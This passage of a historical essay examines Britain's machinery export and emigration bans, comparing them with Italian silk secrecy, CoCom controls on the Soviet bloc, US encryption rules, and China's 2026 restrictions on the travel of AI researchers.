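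Britain's export ban applied to the whole French Empire, so it cannot explain why spinning grew in the north and shrank in the south. Despite the ban, the Empire added about a million spindles in nine years, nearly all of them while it was at war with Britain. French workshops could evidently supply the machines once French mills could sell the yarn. Until then, cheap British yarn had probably held back French spinning more than the machinery ban had.

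The ban may still have contributed by making experience harder to get. In 1786 the manufacturers Joseph Smith and Robert Peel said they would not fear competition from foreigners, who might obtain British machines at any time, because Britain would still have a great advantage in experience using them. A French mill could get that experience by running its own machines, but it could not do so profitably against British yarn. It could also hire British workers, but Juhász thinks the restrictions on emigration and machinery limited this, even though some British engineers came.

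*Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023), a review of research on how governments promoted industry in the nineteenth century, notes some evidence that protection from imports was not enough in countries without access to the technology. France already had that access. In the late 1780s, its government helped put hundreds of English-style carding and spinning machines to work and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine-builders. If the ban had kept those machines and builders out, the blockade might have helped French spinning far less.

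### Gladstone's half of one per cent

By 1843 foreigners had their own machine works, and Gladstone told Parliament, according to Hansard, that they would gain almost nothing from also being able to buy machines from Britain.

He calculated that foreign machine-makers charged 20 to 30 per cent more than English ones for machines of equal quality. If Parliament repealed the ban, a foreigner buying an English machine would still pay about 10 per cent for carriage and 10 to 15 per cent in import duty, so he would save only 5 to 10 per cent. Opponents of repeal had themselves said that machinery came to no more than 5 per cent of the value of the goods it made, so the saving would cut the cost of those goods by a quarter to a half per cent.

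Importing a British machine would have saved a foreign buyer money if the foreign-made one cost 30 per cent more, but at 20 per cent more, freight and duty would have cancelled the saving.

The figure of 5 per cent for machinery is easier to defend. The cotton mill in Hindley's example had £60,000 worth of machines and generated about £60,000 a year in wages and profits. If the machines lasted ten years, they cost £6,000 a year. If the mill also spent £60,000 a year on raw cotton and other supplies, its annual output was worth £120,000, and the machines accounted for 5 per cent of that value.

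The price gap is the least reliable number, as it varied between trades and over time. Tennent said that a new flax-spinning mill at Ghent had cost about £8 a spindle, while better machinery would have cost £4 10s to £5 a spindle in Belfast. The Ghent figure may include a building with room for 50% more spindles, which would exaggerate the difference. The table repeats Gladstone's calculation with this gap and others.

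| Extra price the foreign mill paid | Saving on the machine after repeal, as a share of the English price | Saving on the finished goods |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent (Gladstone's lower figure) | None | None |
| 30 per cent (his higher figure) | 5 to 10 per cent | 0.25 to 0.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent (his figure for smuggled machines, before foreigners made their own) | 25 to 30 per cent | 1.25 to 1.5 per cent |
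| 60 to 78 per cent (Tennent's mill at Ghent) | 35 to 58 per cent | 1.75 to 2.9 per cent |

In the worst case, the ban added less than 3 per cent to the cost of the goods. Foreign manufacturers had much larger handicaps. The Spectator reported in 1841 that lace from Heathcoat's factory in France cost 28 per cent more than lace made in England, even though the factory used English machines, workmen and yarn.

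Gladstone's calculation compares machines of equal quality, so it leaves out the value of a better machine. Tennent had found that continental machines were inferior, and Gladstone himself gave an example of how much quality could matter. In Bolton, in the depth of the depression of 1841 and 1842, a new factory opened because it had slightly improved machinery, while mills with machines only a little older could not stay open. If a slight improvement could decide which mills survived, getting it early was worth far more than half a per cent.

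Repeal would not necessarily give foreigners the newest machines as soon as Lancashire had them. Scottish mills could buy freely from Manchester, yet according to Cookson, Manchester was three or four years ahead of Glasgow in cotton-spinning technology in 1824. Peter Fairbairn, who made flax machinery in Leeds, said that important improvements were in production there months before the Irish spinners who depended on Leeds had heard of them. Mill owners near a machine works tried out new designs and suggested changes, an advantage they would keep whether or not Parliament repealed the ban.

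Gladstone was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to make the foreigner's gain look small, but he was probably right about ordinary cotton machinery in 1843. His calculation is a poor guide to 1789, when Moses Brown could not at any price buy a water frame in America that spun saleable yarn.

### Lost orders and Belgian machines

The cost of the ban fell mainly on British machine-makers, and it depended on the state of trade. In 1824, after domestic demand had raised prices by 20 per cent in less than a year, Thomas Cheek Hewes of Manchester turned down an order from an old customer in Aberdeen because he did not want the trouble of sending the machines. He was too busy to fill even that order, so he lost little by being barred from selling to customers abroad.

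By 1841 trade was poor and machine makers felt the loss of orders. Cookson describes two cases from that year's committee. William Jenkinson said that a Mexican order for cotton-spinning machinery and millwork had gone to Belgium because of the ban. The order was worth £70,000 to £80,000 and would have employed 1,000 people for six months. Thomas Marsden of Salford had a three-year contract worth £30,000 for flax machinery. He built the machinery in France with a workforce that included apprentices and unskilled local men, so the export ban had in effect encouraged his firm to teach people there how to make it.

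Inventors had a similar problem with prohibited machines that they had patented abroad. Philips said that those who did not want to sell the foreign patent had to open a factory on the Continent and travel there repeatedly to supervise it. Gladstone predicted that inventors would leave Britain and that foreign inventors would stop bringing their ideas there, but he named nobody who had done so. Two years earlier, Philips had told the Commons that Americans were patenting in England some of the most important improvements in cotton spinning, which suggests that foreign inventors still found it worthwhile.

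Gladstone's best evidence that the ban harmed Britain was Belgium, whose machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838. He blamed the ban for the rise but admitted that 1838 had been a year of extraordinary speculation. Exports averaged £146,000 over the five years before his speech, about double the 1834 figure.

Some of this growth would have happened anyway. The Cockerills had been building machines at Liège since Napoleon's time, and demand was rising everywhere. Britain's legal machinery exports grew more than sixfold between 1831 and 1840.

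But the ban probably does explain many of Belgium's sales to other countries. Freight and duty to Mexico or Sardinia would have been roughly the same for Belgian and English machines. A buyer therefore had little reason to pay 20 to 30 per cent more for a Belgian machine unless he could not count on getting an English one. In the autumn of 1842, an Italian on his way to Sardinia to collect orders for machinery told Gladstone that he would buy it in England if the government could promise to lift the ban. Gladstone could not promise this, and in August 1843 the man returned from Turin and said he had sent the orders to Belgium.

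In 1842 the government decided to license exports of cotton machinery more freely, but not flax machinery, which allows a rough test of the ban's effect. British machine-makers quoted to Gladstone a foreign manufacturer who said that Zurich had since stopped making cotton machinery because it could not compete with Lancashire. He said that Zurich's buyers of flax machinery wanted to order from Leeds, but would go to France and Belgium if the ban remained. Belgian machine-makers also complained to their minister that British firms were displacing them in the market for the newly licensed machines. The British makers wanted repeal, and the Belgians may have wanted protection, so both had reason to exaggerate. But the contrast between cotton and flax is what one would expect if the ban had been helping foreign machine-makers.

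James Morrison argued in 1841 that Britain's ban on exporting machinery acted as a bounty to Belgian and French machine-makers until they could compete with Britain. Juhász's findings make this more plausible. Napoleon's blockade sheltered French spinners from British yarn, and many of them survived after it ended. The export ban sheltered the machine-makers from British machines in much the same way, and for far longer.

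### After 1843

Opponents of repeal predicted disaster. Herdman, the Belfast witness, warned that if Britain gave France and Belgium its machines without trade concessions in return, it would lose all its trade with them within a few years. The best evidence of what happened after repeal comes from cotton, a much larger industry than linen.

Machinery exports grew after repeal, but the increase is hard to measure. Cookson prints figures, excluding steam engines, for France, Belgium, Holland and the Hanse towns (German trading ports such as Hamburg). Together these markets bought about £252,000 of British machinery in 1851, £498,000 in 1853 and £362,000 in 1854. Legal exports to all of Europe had already reached £253,000 in 1840, though that was an official value rather than a market price and may have included steam engines.

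Cookson thinks repeal's importance is easy to overstate, because smuggling had been so common, and argues that machine-makers turned to exports mainly when their home market slowed. The records of Hattersley, a loom-maker in Keighley, fit this account. The firm began regular sales trips to the Continent only in 1846, and in 1861 it exported 298 of the 829 looms it sold. Platts, a much larger Lancashire firm, exported at least half its output in the decades after repeal.

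These firms sold foreigners almost everything the old laws had tried to keep at home. Clark describes a complete package of machinery, technical information, building expertise, managers and skilled workers to train local staff. Some makers supplied machines on trial. In nine sample years between 1890 and 1914, Platts took 925 orders for ring frames, a later type of spinning machine, and only 110 came from England.

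Bombay's failure to overtake Lancashire suggests that machines were not the main source of Lancashire's success. Indian mills could buy the same equipment, paid much lower wages and could sell in Britain on the same terms as British mills. But in 1912–13 India imported cotton cloth worth $196 million and exported only $40 million worth.

Clark had looked for an explanation in an earlier study of cotton mills, *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987). He calculated that in 1910 one New England mill worker did as much work as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 Germans, or nearly 6 workers in Greece, Japan, India or China. A British worker therefore did about as much as four Indian workers, which offset much of the advantage of low Indian wages. Clark attributed the gap to local culture, arguing that differences in technology, management and training could not explain it.

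The cultural explanation is the most doubtful part of Clark's argument. Wilkins (1987) responded in *Efficiency and Management* with a comment on the role of management, and Japanese mills did better with a college-trained engineer, which suggests that technical knowledge mattered too. But whatever the cause, British workers were still more productive than Indian ones nearly seventy years after Parliament let anyone buy the machines.

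By 1910 Lancashire had fallen behind New England in output per worker, but the repeal of the bans had little to do with this. American mills placed only two of the 925 orders in the Platts sample, and the United States had built up its cotton industry and learned to make its own machines while Britain's bans were still in force.

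## Have other controls on technology lasted longer?

In 1718, the year Parliament first made it a crime to entice artisans abroad, the Crown granted a patent for silk machines that John Lombe, an Englishman, had copied in Italy. The machines reached England about 370 years after Bologna began using them, a far longer delay than any of Britain's rivals had in acquiring a textile machine. Two twentieth-century controls seem to have caused much shorter delays. Western limits on exports to the Soviet bloc probably caused delays of a few years, and American limits on encryption software hardly delayed anyone who wanted it.

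### Silk machines in Bologna and Piedmont

Raw silk thread is too weak for fine weaving until someone twists it, a process called throwing. On a spinning wheel, a worker could twist only one thread at a time, and did so unevenly. By the thirteenth century, craftsmen in Lucca had a machine that twisted several threads at once. Around the middle of the fourteenth century, a merchant from Lucca got a licence to build a water-powered one in Bologna.

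*Silk Mills in the Early Modern Italy* (Comino and Gasparetto, 2020) explains how the later Bolognese machine worked. A water wheel and gears turned a tall central shaft that carried a cage of wooden poles. A fixed frame several levels high surrounded the cage and held spools and reels. As the cage turned, leather-covered rods rubbed against the spools and made them spin, while slanting rods pushed the spokes of small wheels that turned the reels. Each thread ran from a spinning spool through two eyelets to a reel, and twisted on the way. Workers only had to feed in the silk, knot broken threads and collect the finished skeins.

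Bologna had 16 of these mills in 1393 and 353 in 1683, and silk long employed about a third of its inhabitants. The city punished people who took the design elsewhere. In 1601 its court sentenced the spinner Ugolino Menzani to death in his absence for introducing the machine to Modena, though he had argued that Modena had such mills before he arrived. Three years later an artisan from Modena applied to the Venetian Senate for a patent on one. Another Bolognese, Benedetto Fontana, had built a mill in Venetian territory a few years earlier, and Bologna condemned him to death as well. The sentences may have frightened others, but they came too late to keep the machine out of Modena and Venice.

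Venice therefore waited about 250 years, and Modena perhaps less. These figures exaggerate how long the law held, partly because the machine of the 1340s was less automatic than the one Menzani knew. Bologna also had about a hundred small underground channels carrying water through the city, an advantage that nobody could steal. Their flow was weak, but a silk mill needed only a quarter to a third of the power of a grain mill.

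By the 1670s the machines had reached Piedmont, in north-west Italy, where a count who had moved from Bologna built a large mill at Caraglio. The government there also guarded them, and anyone who stole technical secrets faced the death penalty, according to Revolutionary Players' *Thomas Lombe*, an online biography of John's half-brother.

By then the design was public, because Vittorio Zonca had published detailed engravings of the Bolognese machine in 1607. According to a reader's comment on the blog BibliOdyssey (2011), which cites the historian Carlo Cipolla, a copy of Zonca's book was in Oxford's Bodleian Library while Lombe was in Italy trying to steal the secret. An engraving could show which wheel drove which, but an English millwright probably could not learn from it how hard the leather should press on the spools, or what to change when the threads kept breaking.

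Events in Derby support this explanation. In about 1702 Thomas Cotchett, a retired solicitor, had the engineer George Sorocold build a silk mill there with Dutch machinery, but it never made good thread. Lombe worked for Cotchett, then left for Italy, in 1714 by one account and nearer 1717 by others. The BBC's *Killed for spying* describes him slipping into a workshop after dark to sketch the machines by candlelight. He also brought Italian craftsmen home, so he evidently did not mean to rely on sketches alone. Sorocold then worked on a second mill beside the first, and this one succeeded. Both mills had the same town, river and engineer, but the Lombes had a better design and workers who knew it.

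The knowledge then stayed in Derby for some time. Chaloner, in *Sir Thomas Lombe (1685-1739) and the British Silk Industry*, quotes a writer of the period who doubted whether "all the Men now living in the Kingdom could make such another". The writer wanted three or four more mills, at public expense if necessary, so he had reason to stress the danger of depending on a single mill. Parliament later paid the family £14,000, partly in return for not enforcing the patent.

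### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies limited their exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, eventually seventeen, included most NATO countries and Japan. They met in Paris and agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, many of which had both civilian and military uses. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Each government enforced the lists itself, and Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, notes that a member that ignored them faced no international penalty.

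American officials estimated the benefit of the controls in years. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work and estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Both estimates came from people whose work was to defend the controls, and neither separates the effect of the controls from the other reasons the United States was ahead.

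Soviet documents that French intelligence obtained are more informative. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 report by an expert panel, used them to judge how well Western export controls worked. Soviet agencies met only about a third of their requirements for Western technology each year. Intelligence sources thought the agencies paid at least twice the market price for what they got illegally, whereas smugglers of British cotton machinery had charged a premium of about 25 per cent. But about 70 per cent of the Western items the agencies acquired were under export controls, and that share did not fall when the West tightened enforcement in the early 1980s. The panel concluded that controls slowed Soviet buyers and cost them money but rarely stopped them. It could not say whether the delays had held back any weapons.

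A later National Academies panel judged in *Finding Common Ground* (1991) that the Soviet Union was still at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technologies. The Soviet Union probably caused much of that gap itself. Galeev and Sastry describe in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* how a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Soviet engineers also had little chance to learn from American ones in person. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that copying American chips meant the Soviets would always be behind, because the industry kept advancing while they copied.

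Galeev and Sastry nevertheless say that CoCom effectively worked. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful and think Soviet inefficiency may have been the main reason the West stayed ahead. The evidence supports their view, although the controls probably did some harm to an economy that already used foreign technology badly.

### The milling machines

The best-known evasion of CoCom began when John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, helped the Soviets learn that the Americans could track their submarines by propeller noise. To make quieter propellers, the Soviets needed milling machines that could move a cutting tool in many directions at once, but CoCom barred the sale of machines that controlled three or more axes of movement.

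In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, agreed to sell four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and software. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that the companies told their governments the machines had only two axes and were for civilian use. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines, much as a British exporter once passed off spiral cutters as chaff cutters. Wrubel notes that Japanese licensing officials could have caught the first sale because the model on the application did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures.

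The Soviets bought know-how along with the equipment. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips over eighteen months to install it, Soviet engineers visited Japan four times, and the contracts provided for five years of service.

Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before. Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment in breach of the rules. Each seller that broke the rules gave the others less reason to comply. Norwegian police later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, though most were much less advanced.

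Nobody knows how much the sale helped the Soviet navy. A Pentagon official said the navy had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion in response. Other estimates of the damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Pentagon office that publicised the affair was then trying to stop Congress from relaxing export controls. Soviet designers had also made submarines quieter by their own efforts.

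### Encryption software

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an encryption program called PGP, and people abroad soon had copies. The government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. Meanwhile MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the government did not apply the export rule to printed matter. Anyone who typed or scanned in the code had the program itself, unlike Zonca's readers, who could not build the machine from his picture.

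The encryption controls had more effect on ordinary products, since American companies sold versions of their software with weaker encryption abroad. Foreign competitors could write strong encryption themselves, so the American companies lost business and complained, as Britain's machine-makers had. In January 2000 the US government let them export most commercial encryption after a single technical review.

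### What went with a longer delay

The table sets these cases beside Britain's cotton machines. The delays in the last column had many causes besides the controls.

| Technology | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Cooperation among supplying states | Recipient's skills | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk-throwing machines | Bologna, later several Italian states | Hard without experienced workers | None; Venice welcomed Bologna's artisans | Weak in England until Italians came | 250 years to Venice, 370 to England |
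| Cotton-spinning machines | Britain, later also its rivals | Easy for the jenny, harder for the water frame and mule | None | Growing in France and the United States | 4 to 21 years in France, 7 to 20 in the United States |
| Electronics under CoCom | The United States and its allies | Hard, and designs changed quickly | Strong but voluntary | Good scientists, poor use of technology in industry | Perhaps 2 to 5 years |
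| Encryption software | Programmers in many countries | Very easy | Partial | Strong | Little |

Delays were longest when the machines were hard to copy and the recipients lacked experienced workers. Cooperation among the states imposing controls seems to matter less than one might expect, since the delay was longer in silk, where the Italian states competed for one another's artisans, than in electronics, where CoCom's members tried to act together. But a short delay in electronics may have mattered as much as a long one in silk, because a silk mill was still worth copying after three centuries, while a chip could be out of date within a few years.

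Two products controlled by CoCom make a fairer comparison, because the sellers faced the same rules and the buyer was the same. By the late 1980s the Soviets could legally buy personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, and in 1990 CoCom stopped controlling most personal computers. An American customs officer stationed abroad had told the 1987 panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs". To get nine-axis milling machines, by contrast, the Soviets had to find two companies willing to lie to their governments. The small number of suppliers made the machines harder to buy, but the Soviets needed only one willing seller for each part.

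That panel drew a similar distinction in the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*. It thought controls could work only if every technologically advanced country outside the Soviet bloc cooperated. It also thought that goods made and sold in huge numbers, such as some personal computers and memory chips, were impractical to control at all.

### The secrets nobody hears about

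A few famous cases cannot show how often such controls succeed. People remember Lombe because he got the design out, and the milling machines because the sale became a scandal. If a workshop kept a technique secret until it was obsolete, historians would have much less evidence to study.

Bologna's silk voile, a very light fabric used for veils and sieves, came close to being such a case. In *The riddle of secrecy*, Giusberti used the city's criminal archives to show that a merchant named Ludovico Aureli plotted in 1727 to take the industry to Venice, which had promised a 25-year monopoly. The plotters took the looms apart and shipped them in five sacks with mattresses, disguised as travelling beds. Bologna recovered the looms from Venetian customs and persuaded the workers to come home. Forty years later, voile was still a speciality of the city, probably in part because the last step, giving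 the cloth its crinkled finish, took years to learn. The criminal file that records the plot would not exist if Aureli had never tried to move the industry.

The bias can also run the other way, because an undiscovered leak makes a control look successful. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* reports that an inquiry commissioned by Toshiba found burned records and silenced whistle-blowers. By one account, the sale of nine-axis milling machines to the Soviet Union came to light only because an employee of the trading firm that arranged it wrote to CoCom in December 1985, after failing to get money for his silence. If he had been paid, historians might still believe that CoCom had kept these machines from the Soviet Union.

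## What does the record imply for restricting the movement of AI researchers?

In 2026 China adopted an explicit rule for keeping citizens at home to protect its technology, the closest modern counterpart to Britain's act of 1718. The United States lets its AI researchers leave, but it restricts what they may share with foreigners, punishes those who take secrets with them, and decides which foreigners may come to work. China can enforce an exit ban (a government order that stops a named person or group from leaving the country) far better than Britain could. It is less clear that such bans will keep more expertise in the country than they drive away.

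### China's published rules

Premier Li Qiang signed China's new regulation on exit and entry, which the government published on 31 July 2026 and brought into force on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Much of it concerns ordinary matters such as travel warnings, false visa applications and the agents who arrange people's papers. One sentence in Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central government departments forbid Chinese citizens to leave if they break the rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

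In Sinocism's translation of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the technology ban in Article 4 has no fixed term, while the article's other exit bans last from six months to three years. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but it exempts cases where doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might first learn of a ban at the airport.

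Lawyers disagree about how far the article goes. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that the citizen must have broken a rule and that officials may not hold anyone merely because of his occupation or employer. The Japanese trade-control body CISTEC (*出入国管理に関する国務院の規定*, 2026) thinks the article gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific rule such as an export control.

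The wording supports Song and Guan, but the difference matters less than it seems, because China's main law on exit and entry, in force since 2013, already let government departments stop anyone who might endanger national security, with no breach required. The new article mostly makes explicit that leaking technology is one such danger. The government cited illegal technology transfers by people who had gone abroad as one reason for the regulation, in an official question-and-answer text that Webull carries in translation.

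The Chinese rule could also be easy to breach. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether a conversation, a cloud folder or remote access to a computer might count as a transfer of controlled technology. They recommend a legal review before a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. Unlike the act of 1718, the rule does not forbid foreign employment, but an engineer who knows restricted technology can hardly do the same job for a foreign firm without risking a breach.

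### The reported travel approvals

Press reports describe a system that is wider than the published rules and began earlier. In May, two months before the regulation appeared, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited unnamed people saying that some leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which reprints the report, adds that those affected included founders, researchers and executives. Officials selected people for their importance to the country, not simply for their rank or employer.

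China had restricted travel before. State-owned companies hold the passports of their senior executives, and nuclear scientists and prominent academics have faced limits for years. Some private AI engineers already had to report foreign trips, and in 2025 officials reportedly told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. The May policy was new in requiring people at private companies to get permission to travel. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the policy covered, and neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to its questions.

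On 28 September Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that the families of some researchers and executives now also needed approval. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary for a Taiwanese news site, says the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives had to get permission even for short trips. The policy did not ban travel completely, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

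If the report is right, the family rule probably does more to keep people in China than its modest wording suggests, because a researcher whose family stays behind during a conference has a strong reason to come home. Jefferson's compromise was to arrange passage only for artisans' families, which would not work against a state that stops the families from leaving.

Song and Guan find no general system of exit approval in the September regulation, so the approvals must rest on other powers or on private instructions to companies. This makes them hard to challenge or verify. The two Bloomberg reports are consistent with each other and with the official concern about technology leaks, but their details depend on sources whom nobody else can question.

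### The sale of Manus

The government's clearest action against the loss of AI expertise concerned a whole company, Butterfly Effect. It makes Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus on 29 December.

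China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the sale of Manus had complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). By March, the authorities had stopped Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to press reports cited by CISTEC. The Financial Times reported that they had barred two of the founders from leaving.

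On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced an order prohibiting Meta's purchase of Manus and requiring the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives no reasons beyond "laws and regulations". Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported block of a foreign AI acquisition under review rules that took effect in 2021. Meta complied, and by September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

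Britain's consul in Philadelphia could warn an emigrant, but he could not make an American mill give up its British machine-builder. China, by contrast, undid a sale by a company that had already moved to Singapore, and having the founders within its borders probably helped. The order also put the burden on the buyer, as Parliament had tried to put it on recruiters in 1750 by raising their fines.

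Undoing the sale did not necessarily recover the knowledge. Manus said it would delete some users' data from the months under Meta, but Meta's engineers still have whatever they learned from their new colleagues. China has since tried to intervene earlier. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, that are the first at this level of Chinese law to set systematic rules for domestic investors who invest abroad. These may make it harder for the next start-up to move abroad before a foreign buyer appears.

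### How the United States controls know-how

The American deemed-export rule restricts the sharing of technology inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Showing someone a design or explaining it aloud can count as a release. The company must get a licence if it would have needed one to send the same technology to that country. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States, refugees, published information, or basic research that scientists intend to publish.

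American deemed export rules, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, affect chip engineers more than people who train AI models. An American chip company may need a licence before a newly hired Chinese engineer can work on certain designs. But most of the know-how behind a frontier model, such as how to choose training data or fix a failing training run, is not on the control lists. When the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements, so foreign engineers already at American firms could largely continue their work.

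Visa policy has a larger effect because it determines who can take the job. Most companies hire foreign researchers on the H-1B, a temporary visa for specialised work, which the government rations by lottery. In September 2025 President Trump began requiring a $100,000 payment for new applications for workers still abroad. Another visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit, so a famous scientist has an easier route than a promising student. A 2020 proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers whom officials link to China's military technology programmes.

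Researchers already in the United States can move between AI companies with little difficulty. California, where several of the leading companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Federal trade-secret law lets a company sue an employee who takes confidential information, but it does not let judges block the new job. Under that law, judges may restrict the employee's new work only if evidence shows a threat to misuse secrets, not merely because of what the employee knows.

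Criminal law is much harsher towards people who take files. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers into a personal account while secretly working with Chinese start-ups.

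The copied documents made the case possible. Prosecutors would have very little evidence against a researcher who took the same job with only what he remembered. American law therefore protects codified knowledge far better than tacit knowledge, and an American can usually advise a foreign laboratory on how to train a model. This kind of law would have posed little risk to Samuel Slater, who carried no drawings to Rhode Island.

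### Where the researchers train, work and move

China trains a large share of the world's leading AI researchers, and for years many of them went to work in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a major AI conference. It found that 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. But 42 per cent worked in the United States, and only 28 per cent in China.

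*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 more elite AI researchers worked in China than in the United States. Peking and Tsinghua universities led the ranking of institutions, while ETH Zurich and Oxford had dropped out of the top group. Such rankings usually rely on published papers, so they probably miss many researchers at companies that now publish little about their best models. This would understate the American share more than the Chinese one.

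For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The ratio appears to compare how many were living abroad that year, not how many moved during it. Together with the Carnegie finding, it suggests that China caught up by training and employing its own people, with little help from foreigners.

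Chinese researchers who settle in the United States also tend to stay. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China thus has more reason to worry about departures than the United States, which has more to lose if new researchers stop coming.

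### What border control can now do

British port officers failed mainly because they could not tell who was an artisan. China's border officers need only a name and a passport number to identify an AI researcher, and a ministry can send these to every airport. Britain had only an oath to check why someone was travelling, whereas Article 3 of the new regulation lets Chinese officers demand documents and electronic data, and refuse exit to anyone who lies.

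This is the biggest difference from the British case, and it means that one of the 1824 committee's main arguments, that no law could stop a determined artisan from leaving, no longer applies. Some people will still get out, but leaving would be much harder for a senior researcher at Alibaba than it was for a Nottingham lacemaker.

A list of names works only if officials know whom to put on it. In 1789 an official listing the most valuable men in the cotton trade would have started with Arkwright and Strutt, and would hardly have thought of Samuel Slater, Strutt's 21-year-old former apprentice. AI research also depends on young people, and a doctoral student may have an important idea well before any official has heard of her. A list of researchers barred from travelling could go out of date as quickly as Britain's list of prohibited machines did.

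On the other hand, a single emigrant probably matters less to AI than Slater did to early cotton spinning, because training a frontier model takes a large team with many specialities and a great deal of compute. As in the later textile industry, losing a whole team, or a company like Manus, would therefore do more damage than losing one engineer. It would also be easier to stop, since selling a company requires contracts and approvals that a government can inspect.

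### Ways round a closed border

A researcher who cannot leave the country can still help a foreign company by joining its meetings by video or working on its computers remotely. Song and Guan's advice suggests that Chinese officials could treat some of this as an illegal export, but they would have to detect it first, and a video call is harder to detect than a departure from Beijing airport. The foreign company can also hire him in his own country. Microsoft, for example, has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and its staff could contribute to an American company's work without emigrating. French mill owners in the 1780s could not employ spinners remotely, because a spinner had to be beside the machine.

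Publishing research spreads knowledge abroad even when researchers don't travel. DeepSeek, whose leading staff reportedly need permission to leave the country, has published papers explaining how it trained its models and has publicly released the weights. A government that lets the company publish its methods but restricts the travel of the people who developed them must think they know more than the company has published, or expect them to produce something better.

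In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, writes that under tighter restrictions "What stops moving is the tacit layer". Papers and code would still travel, but experience would travel less. Li expects leading scientists and founders to find ways across borders, while students, mid-career engineers and people starting companies become less mobile. If so, restrictions meant for a small elite could mostly harm people no government intended to stop.

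Remote work may weaken Li's argument, since colleagues can pass on some practical judgement by examining the same experiment over video. But an engineer who sits in on a company's daily decisions for a year probably learns more than one who reads its papers and joins an occasional call.

### Leaving early and staying away

The 1824 committee found that fear of the emigration laws had kept some artisans abroad. China may face a worse version of this problem, because its researchers would be right to think that they might not be able to leave again if they returned. Under Article 4, a citizen who broke the law abroad and endangered national security can be barred from leaving for up to three years after coming home. A Chinese researcher at an American AI company has probably not done this, but may worry that an official in Beijing would decide otherwise.

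Restricting people's movement based on their importance also gives them a reason to leave before they become important. Bloomberg's May report said that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. China loses less knowledge when a 24-year-old leaves for a doctorate in California than when a senior engineer leaves, but it also loses the thirty years of work she would have done.

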